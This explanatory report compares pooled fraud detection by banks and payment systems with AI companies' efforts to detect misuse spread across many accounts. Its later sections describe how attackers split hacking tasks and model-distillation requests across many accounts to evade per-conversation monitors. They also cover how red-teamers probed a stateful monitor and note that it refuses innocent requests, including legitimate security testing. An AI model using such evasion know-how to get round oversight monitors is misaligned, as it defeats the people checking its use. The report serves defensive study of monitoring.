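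The two sides disagree more about the purpose of surveillance than about the evidence. Balter and colleagues, whose findings are among the strongest evidence for the critics, still recommend keeping surveillance as a supplement to doctors' reports.

### What carries over to fraud

Fraud investigators could fairly easily copy the use that defenders of health surveillance describe. Once a bank has identified a scam, investigators could use pooled counts to track how quickly it is spreading and whether a warning to customers has worked. Discovering an unknown campaign would be harder, and the health evaluations suggest why.

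Detection depends partly on coverage. In a rural part of England, only 7% of out-of-hours doctors' services sent data. When Colón-González and colleagues simulated full coverage, detection of the smallest water-supply outbreaks rose from 5% to 93%. A fraud-sharing scheme could similarly miss campaigns if it lacks data from the banks where criminals open mule accounts.

The choice of categories also matters. The heating-oil victims would send their banks about ten complaints a day. That increase would be obvious if the eight banks together normally received two complaints a day about fake fuel bills, but it might go unnoticed among all fraud complaints. However, the crew uses several pretexts, so bank staff might file some complaints under billing errors and others under delivery problems, just as New York's program split one school outbreak into diarrhea and vomiting.

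Fraud investigators can follow up more easily than public health investigators, whose patients may go home before anyone takes a specimen. Banks keep records of the payment, the receiving account and the device, which an analyst can check weeks later. A shared mule account can also confirm a link between cases much faster than a New York laboratory identified norovirus.

Other lessons don't transfer because fraud crews, unlike diseases, can adapt to the detector. A crew that learns the rule can contact fewer people each day, spread its victims over more banks, or stop before the counts trigger an alarm. It could also plant misleading reports. A detector's sensitivity to past campaigns may therefore be a poor guide to how well it will catch the next one. Flu also keeps spreading until someone notices it, while the heating-oil crew finishes in three weeks, about as long as England's system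 needed to detect a small water-supply outbreak.

People also seek treatment for serious illness more reliably than they report scams. In the Dutch flower show outbreak, 167 of the 188 people went to the hospital, whereas victims in Gallup's survey reported 13% of scams to federal authorities. The difference disappears for mild illness. Mutawalli and colleagues cite a study in which 30% of people with stomach symptoms sought medical care, while Gallup's respondents reported 55% of scams to a financial institution. But a sick person usually knows within hours that something is wrong, and the hospital routinely records the complaint, while a scam victim may not realize it for weeks and then has to decide whom to tell.

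## What have banks gained by pooling fraud information?

Scam victims tell their banks far more often than they tell the authorities, so banks hold many of the weak signals that a fraud investigator would want to pool. Some banks contact one another about individual cases, and others post details of suspicious customers on a shared platform, but there is little evidence on how many campaigns these methods expose. A few central banks have tested software that analyzes many banks' payments together. Researchers have evaluated this approach much more carefully, though mostly on synthetic data.

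### Sharing one case at a time

US banks share cases under section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act. FinCEN's *Information Sharing Under Section 314(b)* explains that the section protects banks from liability when they exchange information to identify possible money laundering or terrorist activity. Banks register for the program voluntarily.

On June 12, 2026, FinCEN replaced its 2020 fact sheet on Section 314(b) information sharing with one clarifying that banks may share information about suspected fraud. They may share it in real time, by phone, in writing or through an electronic platform, and the fact sheet doesn't limit the types of personal information they may share, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's commentary *FinCEN Expands Section 314(b) Information-Sharing Guidance to Incorporate Fraud*. The U.S. Treasury's examples include security camera footage, internet addresses,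 several accounts with similar identifying information, and a newly added payee followed by a large transfer.

The change is smaller than it sounds, because the 2020 fact sheet already listed fraud among the crimes whose proceeds banks could discuss. Banks still hesitated because they were unsure how far the program reached and worried about confidentiality, according to McDermott's *FinCEN clarifies the scope of Section 314(b)*, another law firm's commentary. In American Banker's *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says*, Daniel Stipano, a former official at a federal bank regulator, points out that the law's safe harbor covers money laundering, not fraud, and that no court has tested it. A later administration could also rewrite the guidance, so the industry wants Congress to put the protection into law.

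If one of the heating-oil crew's victims complains, her bank can call the bank that holds the payee's account. The two banks could then find as many as fifty victims, without any statistics, by checking who else paid into the account and which phone was used to log in to it. But mule account holders move the money on within a day or two, so the banks can save it only if the victim notices quickly and both banks act at once.

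Section 314(b) also covers only financial institutions, so it doesn't help a bank obtain the crew's messages from a phone company or social platform. It is also unclear how often this kind of sharing works. The only figures on FinCEN's page about the program date from July 2022. They cover participation and reporting, so they are little help in judging how much fraud the sharing prevented.

### Singapore's shared platform

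Singapore has a more formal system called COSMIC, which its central bank and financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), launched with six large commercial banks in April 2024. A bank may share information about a customer who shows red flags and crosses set thresholds, according to the Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore has a robust framework for combatting financial crime*.

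The thresholds protect innocent customers by stopping banks from sharing vague suspicions about them. But they also require each bank to judge its own evidence before sharing anything, so banks never share the weakest signals. A receiving bank that held eight of the heating-oil crew's accounts, each with ten ordinary-looking payments, might have no evidence strong enough to post.

The best account of COSMIC's results is in *Mutual Evaluation of Singapore* (2026) by FATF, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. In the platform's first year, before sharing became mandatory, the banks filed 461 additional suspicious transaction reports involving about $1.2 billion, closed 1,152 suspicious accounts and placed another 91 customers under closer monitoring. The platform also led to the detection of two suspicious networks, according to *S'pore tough on financial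 crime but some improvements needed* (Sun, 2026).

The reports averaged about $2.6 million each, whereas the heating-oil crew takes $192,000 in total and about $4,800 through each mule account. The reported sums are large partly because COSMIC began with three risks other than consumer fraud: the misuse of companies, the misuse of trade finance, and the financing of weapons of mass destruction.

The results count the banks' actions, not how many of the 1,152 accounts belonged to criminals. A suspicious transaction report also doesn't prove a crime. FATF found that Singapore's financial intelligence unit passed on, in one form of intelligence, 11% of the reports it received, and that 17% of those started an investigation. At those rates, 461 reports would lead to about nine investigations. COSMIC's reports are probably better than average, since banks can draw on what other banks know, but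 FATF doesn't say how many led to further action. The two networks are the closest the results come to a count of campaigns.

After FATF recommended expanding the platform, MAS decided in 2026 to add more major banks and to cover more than the three original risks within two years. According to Fintech News Singapore, MAS is weighing wider sharing against the risk of "undue de-risking", in which banks drop customers who merely look risky.

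### Project Hertha

The operator of a national payment system can look for fraud without waiting for a bank to become suspicious, because transfers between banks pass through its system. *Project Hertha* tested in 2025 how much the operator could add to what banks find on their own. The Innovation Hub of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, ran the project with the Bank of England.

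No suitable set of real payments had every criminal account marked, so the team created an artificial one. They trained generative AI on anonymized bank records and used it to produce a year of transactions for artificial customers who resembled the UK population in income, spending and other respects. They assigned the customers to eight artificial banks and compared the result with real payment statistics until the two matched well. They then used a simulation to add 2,000 money-laundering schemes based on published reports and expert advice.

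The finished data set had 1.8 million accounts and 308 million transactions. About 1% of accounts and 0.04% of transactions were illicit, or roughly nine accounts per scheme and seven illicit transactions per illicit account. The schemes followed ten patterns. In a "fan-in", for example, many accounts pay into one, as the heating-oil victims do. In a cycle, the money returns to where it started.

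Each bank had all the data on its own customers, across all payment methods. The payment system had data on transfers between all the banks, but only the time, amount and purpose of each one and a code for the sender and receiver. The team trained detectors on the first nine months and tested them on the last three. They left three of the ten patterns out of training to see how well the detectors recognized new methods.

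Every detector flagged 1% of accounts to make the comparison fair. About 1% of accounts were illicit, so a detector's precision was roughly the share of illicit accounts it found. A detector that found 44% of them was right in about 44% of its alerts.

| Share of illicit accounts found | Banks alone | Payment system alone | Both together | Payment system without past cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
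| Patterns in the training data | 52% | 48% | 57% | 8% |
| New patterns | 33% | 31% | 41% | 5% |
| All patterns | 44% | 39% | 49% | 6% |

Together, the banks and the payment system found 49% of fraud, five percentage points more than the banks alone. The gain was larger for new patterns of fraud, where the share found rose from 33% to 41%. The banks fed the payment system's risk score into their own detectors, which learned from past cases when to rely on it. Using the higher of the two scores worked less well. The payment system did worse alone than the banks did, because seeing every bank's transfers was less useful than knowing a lot about each customer.

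Most of the benefit came from schemes that used many accounts at several banks, and detection accuracy doubled for some of these. The payment system was much less useful for schemes that used few accounts or mixed transfers with cash. The heating-oil crew's scheme, with 40 mule accounts at five banks, is closer to those where pooling helped.

A better detector might increase the benefit of pooling. The team also tried a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, adapted to financial records. They measured its average precision, which summarizes how accurate a detector's alerts are across all alarm levels, with 1 as a perfect score. On new patterns, the payment system scored 0.23 with the transformer, up from 0.10 with the simpler detector, while the banks scored 0.19 with a transformer. The pooled transfers apparently contained information about unfamiliar schemes that the simpler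 detector had missed.

A payment system can also choose to raise fewer alarms. About 5% of alerts were false when one system flagged only the 500 riskiest accounts, compared with 73% when it flagged enough accounts to find 51% of the illicit ones.

### Searching without past cases

All the detectors that performed well had learned from labelled data, in which someone had marked the illicit accounts. The team also tested a detector that used no labels and looked for accounts that behaved differently from the rest. It found 6% of the illicit accounts, six times as many as flagging 1% of accounts at random would have found, but 92% to 95% of its alerts were false. It could not distinguish a launderer from someone who had just sold a house or received an inheritance.

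This result matters most for unknown campaigns, because nobody has yet confirmed any of their cases. Labels from older crimes can help if the new campaign resembles them. In Hertha, detectors trained on seven patterns found 31% of the accounts in the other three patterns, compared with 5% for the detector without labels.

However, the three patterns weren't entirely new. In one of them, new accounts suddenly changed their behavior, moved money rapidly and dealt with risky countries, and the transfers formed a shape the team called a "stack". Each of these features also appeared in at least one of the seven training patterns. The result for a campaign with a truly new method would probably be between the 31% and the 5%.

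The labels were also unrealistically complete. The team had created the criminal accounts, so it could label every one in the seven training patterns. Real investigators miss most financial crime. The report cites an estimate by Europol, the EU's police agency, that countries intercept and recover less than 2% of illicit funds. In real training data, uncaught criminals are labeled innocent, so a detector learns to treat their behavior as normal.

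A single campaign is much rarer than all financial crime put together. Suppose the crew's 40 mule accounts are among 100,000 accounts, or 0.04% of the total, compared with 1% in Hertha. If each detector flagged 1,000 accounts and found the same share of its targets as before, the one without labels would catch two or three of the mules (6%). The one with labels would catch about 16, along with 984 accounts unrelated to the crew. Some of those might belong to other criminals, but an investigator couldn't tell from the list which accounts formed a campaign.

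The synthetic data also contained no business accounts, which include some of the innocent accounts most likely to cause false alarms. An oil dealer, for example, might receive first-time payments from dozens of households after a cold snap. The real false alarm rate for a fan-in detector could therefore be much higher.

The team suggests that an operator could get the first labels from banks' past fraud reports or police intelligence, create artificial cases, or start without labels and build up a record as investigators check the alerts. The team also proposes starting from a confirmed criminal account and tracing the accounts connected to it, a method Hertha didn't test. That would suit the heating-oil case, but only after someone had recognized one of the payments as fraud.

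### Why other tests showed larger gains

BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Aurora* (2023) reported far better results from an earlier test on synthetic data. The test simulated payments among people and businesses at 29 institutions in six countries, with complex laundering schemes hidden among them. The team compared what a detector could find using data from one institution, one country and all the countries. Using data from all the countries worked best. Pooling found up to three times as much laundering as the existing approach and produced 80% fewer false alarms.

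Aurora found a threefold gain and Hertha a 12% gain partly because they used different baselines. Aurora compared its pooled system with banks that worked alone and used fixed rules, such as an alert for any payment above a certain size. The pooled system also replaced those rules with machine learning, which a bank could adopt without sharing anything, so some of the improvement may not have come from pooling. Hertha gave the banks and the payment system equivalent detectors, so its smaller gain is a better estimate of what the additional data contributed. Aurora also focused on complex networks of accounts, some of them across borders, where one bank sees very little.

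Swift, the cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, announced another large gain in September 2025 from a test with 13 banks. The test used federated learning, in which a shared model learns from each bank's records without the records leaving the bank. The shared model was twice as effective at spotting known frauds as one trained on a single bank's data. But the test used ten million artificial transactions, and Swift planned to use real ones only in the next phase. The figure also doesn't measure how well the model detects new types of fraud or how often it raises false alarms.

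Unlike the payment system in Hertha, federated learning lets a small bank with 50 confirmed scams learn from thousands of cases at other banks, so it recognizes familiar scams sooner. But the resulting detector doesn't necessarily reveal that ten customers of seven banks paid the same account. Finding that link requires matching the banks' records, which raises harder questions about privacy. Five Dutch banks set up a company to monitor their payments jointly, but it ran into limits in data protection law.

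### Evidence from real customers

Singapore is running the most relevant trial on real payments. In May 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) announced that it was working with five banks, the police and the government's technology agency to test whether detectors trained on pooled data are better at spotting scams. The banks contributed historical transactions with account numbers replaced by codes, according to *MAS collaborates with banking industry to harness artificial intelligence*, a copy of the announcement published by the business information association BIIA. The organizers will delete the data after the trial.

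This trial addresses several of Hertha's weaknesses because it uses real payments and focuses on scams rather than money laundering in general. Police records could also supply confirmed cases, although victims who never reported the scam will still be missing. But the trial has no results yet. In *Remarks on the MAS Annual Report 2025/2026*, Chia (2026), the head of MAS, said he expected findings in 2027 and that they would help decide whether to set up a permanent industry-wide system. A test on past transactions also can't show whether a bank would have acted on an alert in time, or how scammers would have changed their methods once the system was running.

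There is some evidence that close cooperation can stop scams in progress. Singapore Police Force's *Anti-Scam Centre and Five Banks Collaborate to Foil Over 600 Scam Attempts* (2026) describes a two-month operation in which police officers worked alongside bank staff. The police recorded 16,821 scam and cybercrime cases in the first half of 2026, or about 5,600 every two months, so the operation stopped roughly one attempt for every nine recorded cases. But the count of foiled attempts doesn't show how many innocent payments staff held up, or whether pooling information contributed more than the extra attention from police and bank staff.

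National totals can't show whether pooling has reduced fraud either. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026*, scam and cybercrime cases fell by 14% from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026. But the savings that customers protected with Money Lock, a feature that blocks digital transfers, almost doubled in the year to May 2026, to about S$47 billion. Banks also impose cooling-off periods on risky transactions, and the police credit the decline to the combined efforts of government, industry and the public. COSMIC is unlikely to explain much of the decline, since it wasn't designed for consumer scams.

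Exchanges between banks and online platforms can connect payments with the profiles that scammers use, which even complete payment data can't do alone. In October 2024 Meta said that information from two British banks, NatWest and Metro Bank, had helped it remove about 20,000 accounts connected to a network that sold fake concert tickets. In Australia, Meta said 102 reports from a financial industry exchange led it to remove about 9,000 scam pages and 8,000 AI-generated advertisements that misused celebrities. That is more than 160 removals per report, which suggests that a confirmed payment to a scammer can be a strong lead for a platform.

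Takedown counts can exaggerate progress because they don't show how many people had already paid, how many of the removed accounts were innocent or how quickly the scammers opened new ones. They also don't show whether pooling can find an unknown campaign, because each report begins with fraud that a bank has already identified. Google joined a broader project in 2024, the Global Signal Exchange, and said it had shared more than 100,000 web addresses of fraudulent merchants in a pilot. That figure measures how much information companies exchange, not how much fraud they prevent, since scammers may have abandoned an address before it is shared.

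### Obstacles to sharing

**Voluntary participation** leaves gaps that criminals can use. A bank that investigates and shares a case pays for the work, but much of the benefit goes to other banks and their customers. OCC's *FinCEN Guidance on Voluntary Information Sharing* (2026) encourages US national banks to take part, but registration under section 314(b) remains optional.

Suppose that six of the ten payments into each heating-oil mule account come from banks that share information. Even if each payment is independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, the six pooled payments multiply the odds of fraud by only 729, compared with 59,049 for all ten. Odds that started at 1 to 100,000 would rise to about 1 to 137. If the receiving bank doesn't share information, investigators also lose the device and login records that could connect the mule accounts. A payment system has the advantage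 of recording transfers for every bank that uses it, but it misses cash and payments on other networks.

Banks also use **incompatible definitions of fraud**. As with New York's illness categories, this can split one campaign's complaints among several counts. The damage is worse for a detector that learns from past cases. If a bank records a heating-oil victim's complaint as a customer mistake because the victim authorized the payment, the detector is given that payment as an example of innocent behavior.

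The GAO has found that US agencies have no common definition of a scam, which makes their figures difficult to combine. In 2024 the Federal Reserve published a voluntary classification, the ScamClassifier model, to help organizations describe scams consistently. A shared definition would make counts easier to compare, but bank staff would also have to ask customers the same questions. If nobody asks how the scammer made contact, banks can't tell from the category that 300 victims got a call from the same cloned voice.

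**Slow feedback** limits what a detector can learn. In the system the Hertha team proposed, the payment system flags an account, the bank investigates and reports the outcome, and the detector learns from it. Without that report, the operator can't tell whether the account belonged to a money mule or to a student who had sold a car. The team suggests that banks distinguish between different outcomes, citing research that this improves the detection of money laundering.

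Confirmation of fraud may come too late to stop the campaign that prompted the alert. If a victim takes two weeks to notice and the bank takes another month to investigate, a detector that learns only from confirmed cases is six weeks behind, while the heating-oil crew finishes in three. Provisional labels, such as unconfirmed customer complaints, would arrive sooner but would include honest mistakes and disputes with real businesses. If the crew changes its methods for each campaign, the detector will have learned to recognize only earlier ones. The delay matters less if the crew reuses its methods.

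## Can AI companies detect misuse that is spread over many accounts?

An AI company can sometimes see more of a campaign than any bank. If the heating-oil crew wrote all 6,000 messages with one company's model, that company can compare them all without a sharing agreement. But the crew can divide the work among many accounts, so that each looks like a single bookkeeper's. The company then has to work out which accounts belong together, using either linking features, such as payment details and internet addresses, or patterns in the requests. Two papers from 2026 tested the second approach. Both found that comparing accounts catches campaigns that a monitor of single accounts misses, and in both the monitors performed worse as hostile accounts became rarer.

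### Reviewing groups of conversations

Most automated monitors check one conversation at a time for harm. Clio, which Anthropic introduced in December 2024, was an early published tool for reviewing conversations in groups. A language model notes what each conversation is about, and a program puts conversations with similar notes into clusters. The model then writes a title and a short description for each cluster, leaving out personal details. Analysts read these descriptions instead of the conversations and never see clusters with too few users.

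Anthropic built Clio mainly to learn how people use its models, but in 2024 the tool also helped the company find a network of automated accounts that used similar prompts to write spam for search engines. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the pattern across accounts did, and the company removed the accounts.

Clio processes past conversations in batches, which is too slow to interrupt an attack. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) points out that the computation needed to regroup everything for each new request grows with the square of the number of conversations. With 100,000 earlier conversations, one regrouping would take about five billion comparisons.

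### A monitor that remembers other accounts

Brown and colleagues built a faster version that compares each new request only with a summary of each cluster. They call it stateful because it keeps a record of earlier requests from all accounts. It handles a request in four steps:

1. **Score the request.** A language model that sees only the current conversation rates how suspicious it is, from 0 to 1.
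2. **Find similar requests.** A program turns the conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The conversation joins the cluster whose center is closest, or starts a new cluster if none is close enough.
3. **Add up the evidence.** Each cluster keeps its suspicious conversations, without duplicates. The monitor adds up the highest few scores and checks whether the total passes a threshold.
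4. **Review the cluster.** If it does, a language model reads the new request alongside the most suspicious earlier ones and decides whether to refuse it.

Suppose the company refuses any request that scores 0.9 or more. Five accounts send related requests that score 0.5, 0.45, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.35, so the company refuses none of them. But the scores total 2.1, and if the threshold for five scores is 2, the monitor sends the cluster to the reviewer. The monitor also requires each of the five requests to be at least moderately suspicious, so that a large cluster of harmless requests doesn't qualify. A single request that looks bad, but not bad enough to refuse, goes straight to the reviewer.

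The reviewer is instructed to give more weight to evidence from several sessions than to repetition within one. In the tests, the reviewer and the model that gave the first score were both GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from April 2025, so the reviewer's advantage was the additional evidence. Few requests reach the reviewer, and the system adds almost no delay for about 99% of traffic.

To test the monitor, the researchers built an automated attacker that split hacking exercises among separate accounts. The espionage group that Anthropic exposed in November 2025 had similarly split its work into harmless-looking jobs. An ordinary monitor caught nearly all attacks that stayed within one conversation, but only about 20% of the split ones. The researchers then hid 50 split attacks among 10 or 100 times as many innocent conversations, mostly from public collections of coding and web-browsing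 sessions.

| Innocent conversations per hostile one | What the monitor compares | Campaigns caught | Innocent conversations refused | Refusals per million innocent conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation | 75.0% | 2.72% | 27,200 |
| 10 | Many accounts | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% | 23,500 to 30,900 |
| 100 | One conversation | 55% | 1.47% | 14,700 |
| 100 | Many accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% | 14,700 |
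| 100 | One conversation | 85% | 9.01% | 90,100 |
| 100 | Many accounts | 85% | 4.30% | 43,000 |

At the same false alarm rate of 1.47%, the stateful monitor, which compares accounts, caught 65.8% of campaigns and the ordinary monitor caught 55%, a difference of about five campaigns in 50. The difference is clearer at higher sensitivity, where the ordinary monitor had to refuse more than twice as many innocent conversations as the stateful one to catch 85% of campaigns. The researchers estimate that the stateful monitor also intervened about 30% sooner, which matters because the later steps of an attack do the most damage.

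Even a 1.47% rate means many refusals for a large service. If a million conversations contained ten campaigns, the monitor would catch six or seven of them and refuse about 14,700 innocent conversations, more than 2,000 for each campaign caught. "Caught" means only that the monitor refused at least one of the campaign's requests, so an operator could continue from other accounts until the company found and banned those accounts.

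The real rate could be higher or lower. The researchers counted all hacking exercises as forbidden so that they would have something to detect, and they acknowledge in their instructions to the reviewer that this policy may block legitimate defensive work. A real service has customers who test security for a living, and their requests would look much like the attacks. Campaigns would also make up less than one conversation in 100, and Brown and colleagues found that their monitor's advantage shrinks as innocent traffic grows very large.

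Six people then spent two months trying to defeat the monitor, with full access to its scores and clusters. They opened 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user names and found weaknesses, which the researchers used to revise the design. One weakness caused false alarms because ambiguous requests stayed in a cluster's memory too long and made later ones look suspicious. The monitor could also catch ordinary attempts to get around a model's rules, because people reuse variations of the same attempt across accounts. It flagged harmful requests more often as related evidence built up in other sessions, but a longer history within one conversation soon stopped improving detection. The researchers say a determined attacker can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

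The method works only if the first step scores hostile requests at least slightly higher than innocent ones. That is plausible for hacking, because scanning a network or testing a password is a little suspicious even when the stated reason is innocent, but a polite reminder about an unpaid bill is not suspicious. If the heating-oil crew's requests scored no higher than a real bookkeeper's, adding up 6,000 of them would show only that many people write payment reminders. Brown and colleagues tested only cyberattacks, so their results may not hold for fraud.

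### How innocent groups limit detection

*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) studies a harder case, in which the company has no useful features for linking accounts and must rely on what they ask. The accounts work together to copy a model by collecting its answers to train a competing one. Training one model on another's answers is called distillation, and AI developers often do it with their own models. It becomes misuse when a competitor does it without permission.

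A monitor that looks for the most coordinated group of accounts will find one every week, because innocent users coordinate too. A homework deadline sends hundreds of students to the same problems, and a firm's software sends the same template from several accounts. A monitor can therefore detect a campaign only if the campaign stands out more than the most distinctive innocent group that week. Khilar calls this the benign-coordination barrier. To measure it, a company can record the highest coordination score from each past week without a campaign. To raise a false alarm in only 1% of such weeks, it must set its alarm threshold above 99% of those scores.

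The barrier becomes a strict limit when an innocent group sometimes behaves exactly like the campaign. Let α be the false alarm rate and π the probability that such a group appears in a given week. Then

sensitivity ≤ α / π

Suppose the identical innocent group appears in 5% of weeks without a campaign, and the company allows false alarms in 1% of those weeks. Out of 10,000 such weeks, 500 contain the innocent group and at most 100 can have false alarms. Even if all 100 false alarms fall in those 500 weeks, the alarm goes off in only 20% of them. A week with the campaign looks the same as a week with the innocent group, so the alarm will catch the campaign at most 20% of the time. To catch it 80% of the time, the company would have to accept false alarms in 4% of weeks without a campaign.

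Better software cannot overcome this limit, because it applies to every possible test of the same data. The company needs evidence that differs between the campaign and the innocent group. In the heating-oil case, if real dealers' reminder requests looked just like the crew's after every cold snap, the wording could never distinguish them, but a shared payment card or a check of the business behind each account might.

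When the campaign differs from innocent groups only slightly, time can make up for weak evidence. If weeks are independent, the best possible test needs on average about

ln(1/α) / D weeks

where D is the average amount by which one week's evidence raises the logarithm of the odds. With a 1% false alarm rate, ln(1/α) is 4.6. Evidence that typically doubles the odds each week has a D of 0.69, so detection takes about seven weeks. To detect the heating-oil crew within its three weeks, the evidence would have to multiply the odds by about 4.6 every week.

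### Seventeen weeks of real conversations

Khilar tested these ideas on WildChat, a public log of real conversations with ChatGPT, treating each disguised internet address as an account. The copying campaigns were artificial, each with 50 accounts that replaced ordinary ones and together sent about 1,640 requests a week. No account was busier than a typical user. After developing the detectors on about a million messages, Khilar stopped changing them and ran them once on 17 later weeks, from May to September 2024.

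The detectors summarize the topics each account asks about, compare them with normal traffic from the previous four weeks, and look for accounts that depart from normal together. The "two-scale" detector scores the most prominent group on how strongly it concentrates on one broad topic without making the near-identical requests typical of innocent groups. "Hollowed selection" picks the group by the direction in which accounts depart from normal, ignoring the size of each departure. "Multi-outlier selection" scores up to 20 groups and keeps the highest score.

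| Share of the 17 weeks' tests that raised an alarm | Two-scale | Hollowed selection | Multi-outlier selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No campaign (target 1%) | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Campaign that sends a focused set of math problems | 86% | 100% | 97% |
| Campaign that sends random real requests | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Innocent test of the model from ten accounts | 87% | 100% | 97% |
| Innocent test of the model from three accounts | 88% | 34% | 93% |

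Focused campaigns were caught in 86% to 100% of weeks. In the development weeks, monitors that judged each account separately caught at most 1%. Higher criticism, a test for rare and faint signals, also caught at most 1% in the development weeks when Khilar applied it to the accounts' individual p-values.

Innocent tests are a serious source of false alarms. Developers often send a model a standard set of questions to measure how good it is, and a team may do this from several accounts. During development of the two-scale detector, such groups set it off in about 80% of weeks, as often as copying did, and the rate was even higher in the 17 later weeks. The detector responds to any group of accounts that suddenly share a topic. A company could ask customers to register their tests in advance, but it would then need a way to check that a registered test wasn't copying.

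When the two-scale detector did raise an alarm in the development weeks, 94% to 100% of the accounts it flagged belonged to the campaign. But it flagged only 12% to 31% of the campaign's accounts, so an alarm gives a human reviewer a starting point rather than a full list.

Choosing the alarm level was difficult, as it was for the scans of medicine sales. A threshold set once on early weeks triggered alarms in 12% of later weeks, instead of the intended 1%. Shuffling accounts at random to simulate a normal week also failed, because it broke up the innocent groups that the detector should not flag. The detectors worked only when Khilar compared each week with whole past weeks. Innocent coordination also changes over time, and by one measure it roughly doubled between the development weeks and the later ones.

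The most important limit is scale. The 50 campaign accounts made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in each test week, but they would be only 0.05% of the accounts on a service with 100,000 active accounts. Khilar found no usable detector when the campaign's share was 2.5% or less, because the detectors either missed the campaign or raised too many false alarms. In one set of simulations, the two-scale detector caught every campaign at a 20% share and none at 0.5%. The campaign's accounts would have passed the threshold at every share if scored as a group, but the detector failed to pick out the right group to score. An analyst studying payments has the same difficulty without a linking feature.

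Detection improved greatly when Khilar supplied 30% of a campaign's accounts as a lead. A search for accounts with similar patterns then recovered 96% to 100% of the whole campaign. The test made this easier, because the thresholds relied on knowing which weeks were innocent and the size of the campaign was given. Still, this is the strongest evidence in either paper for using the content of requests to extend a case that began with something else, such as a shared payment card.

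Campaigns designed to resemble ordinary use mostly escaped detection, but the answers they collected were less useful for training a model. Khilar trained a small model on the answers each campaign would have collected. The campaigns that no detector caught improved its math score by at most 42% as much as an easily detected campaign did. This result comes from one small model, one math test and two training runs, and it may not apply to fraud. Someone copying a model needs unusual requests to learn much from the answers, while the heating-oil crew needs only ordinary business letters, so it loses little by blending in.

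Khilar also simulated a more active check, in which the company slows a suspicious group's service at random times and watches whether the work moves to other accounts. The check caught every simulated campaign that moved its work. But it also flagged innocent teams with backup accounts 82% to 98% of the time, and a full test takes twelve weeks.

### The copying campaigns of 2026

AI companies have described several campaigns spread over many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000.

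One prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully, which would be unremarkable from any customer. Anthropic says the pattern became clear when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all seeking the same narrow ability. To identify the companies behind the accounts, Anthropic also used internet addresses, request metadata and, in DeepSeek's case, shared payment methods and synchronized timing. In some cases, other firms had seen the same operators on their own services.

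Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A sudden change shared by many accounts is useful evidence, though many honest customers also switch to new models right away.

Later campaigns were even larger. Khilar cites Anthropic's September 2026 report of one that used over 3,500 accounts for more than 151 million exchanges in three months. That is several hundred exchanges per account per day, enough to detect by monitoring accounts individually. The accounts were also easy to connect because they all used the same fixed prompt.

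A campaign against OpenAI left much fainter traces on each account. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a July 2026 effort to extract its models' hidden reasoning. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that about 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests fitting the pattern on July 24 and 25, an average of four each. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by July 28, when OpenAI says it had fully stopped the operation. The earliest activity was on July 1, so the campaign lasted about four weeks, slightly longer than the heating-oil fraud.

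OpenAI attributes a core part of the activity to people working for Moonshot AI. According to Johnson, the company published no technical evidence for this and said it was unclear whether all the activity was connected. Outsiders therefore can't check how many of the 15,000 users belonged to one campaign.

The signs of distillation that OpenAI looks for include customers using its models to grade answers, trying to extract reasoning or generating large amounts of training data, according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem*. Both software and human reviewers look for these signs. In November 2026, OpenAI described its defenses in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on that document, OpenAI now acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week and removes connected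 accounts together. That number rose sharply over the summer.

That doesn't show how accurate the enforcement is. OpenAI gave no figure for how many legitimate requests it had blocked by mistake. If 1% of 10,000 weekly removals were wrong, 100 innocent customers would lose their accounts each week. Anthropic said in October 2026 that its new checks for reasoning extraction wrongly stop fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests, or 1,000 in every million. Those checks look at individual requests for one specific kind of misuse, so the figure is little help in estimating how often a company wrongly connects innocent accounts to a campaign.

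AI companies may also be worse at detecting fraud than their success against model copying suggests. When a competitor copies a model, the AI company is the victim and has records of nearly everything that happened on its service. But the harm from a crew defrauding heating-oil customers happens elsewhere, and the company may never learn that any of its users' letters led to a theft.

### What AI companies share with one another

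One company's records are incomplete if operators use several companies' models. OpenAI banned a group of Chinese-language accounts that had sought help with phishing and malware, and accounts from a probably Russian influence operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for another company's video generator. In a joint warning published in September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies and said they divide the work of their copying campaigns among providers and platforms so that no single one can detect it.

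AI companies share information about threats mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and that Amazon and Meta later joined. The members announced their information-sharing agreement in March 2025. According to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, they can exchange information about likely attackers, methods of attack, technical signs of an intrusion, and dangerous abilities they find in their models. In *The AI Security Landscape*, her testimony to Congress, the Forum's director calls this system the first of its kind.

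By April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the forum to help one another detect model copying, according to people familiar with the arrangement cited in Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). Anthropic says it also gives technical indicators to cloud providers and the authorities. OpenAI told the forum about the July campaign and warned that other companies' models had the same weakness.

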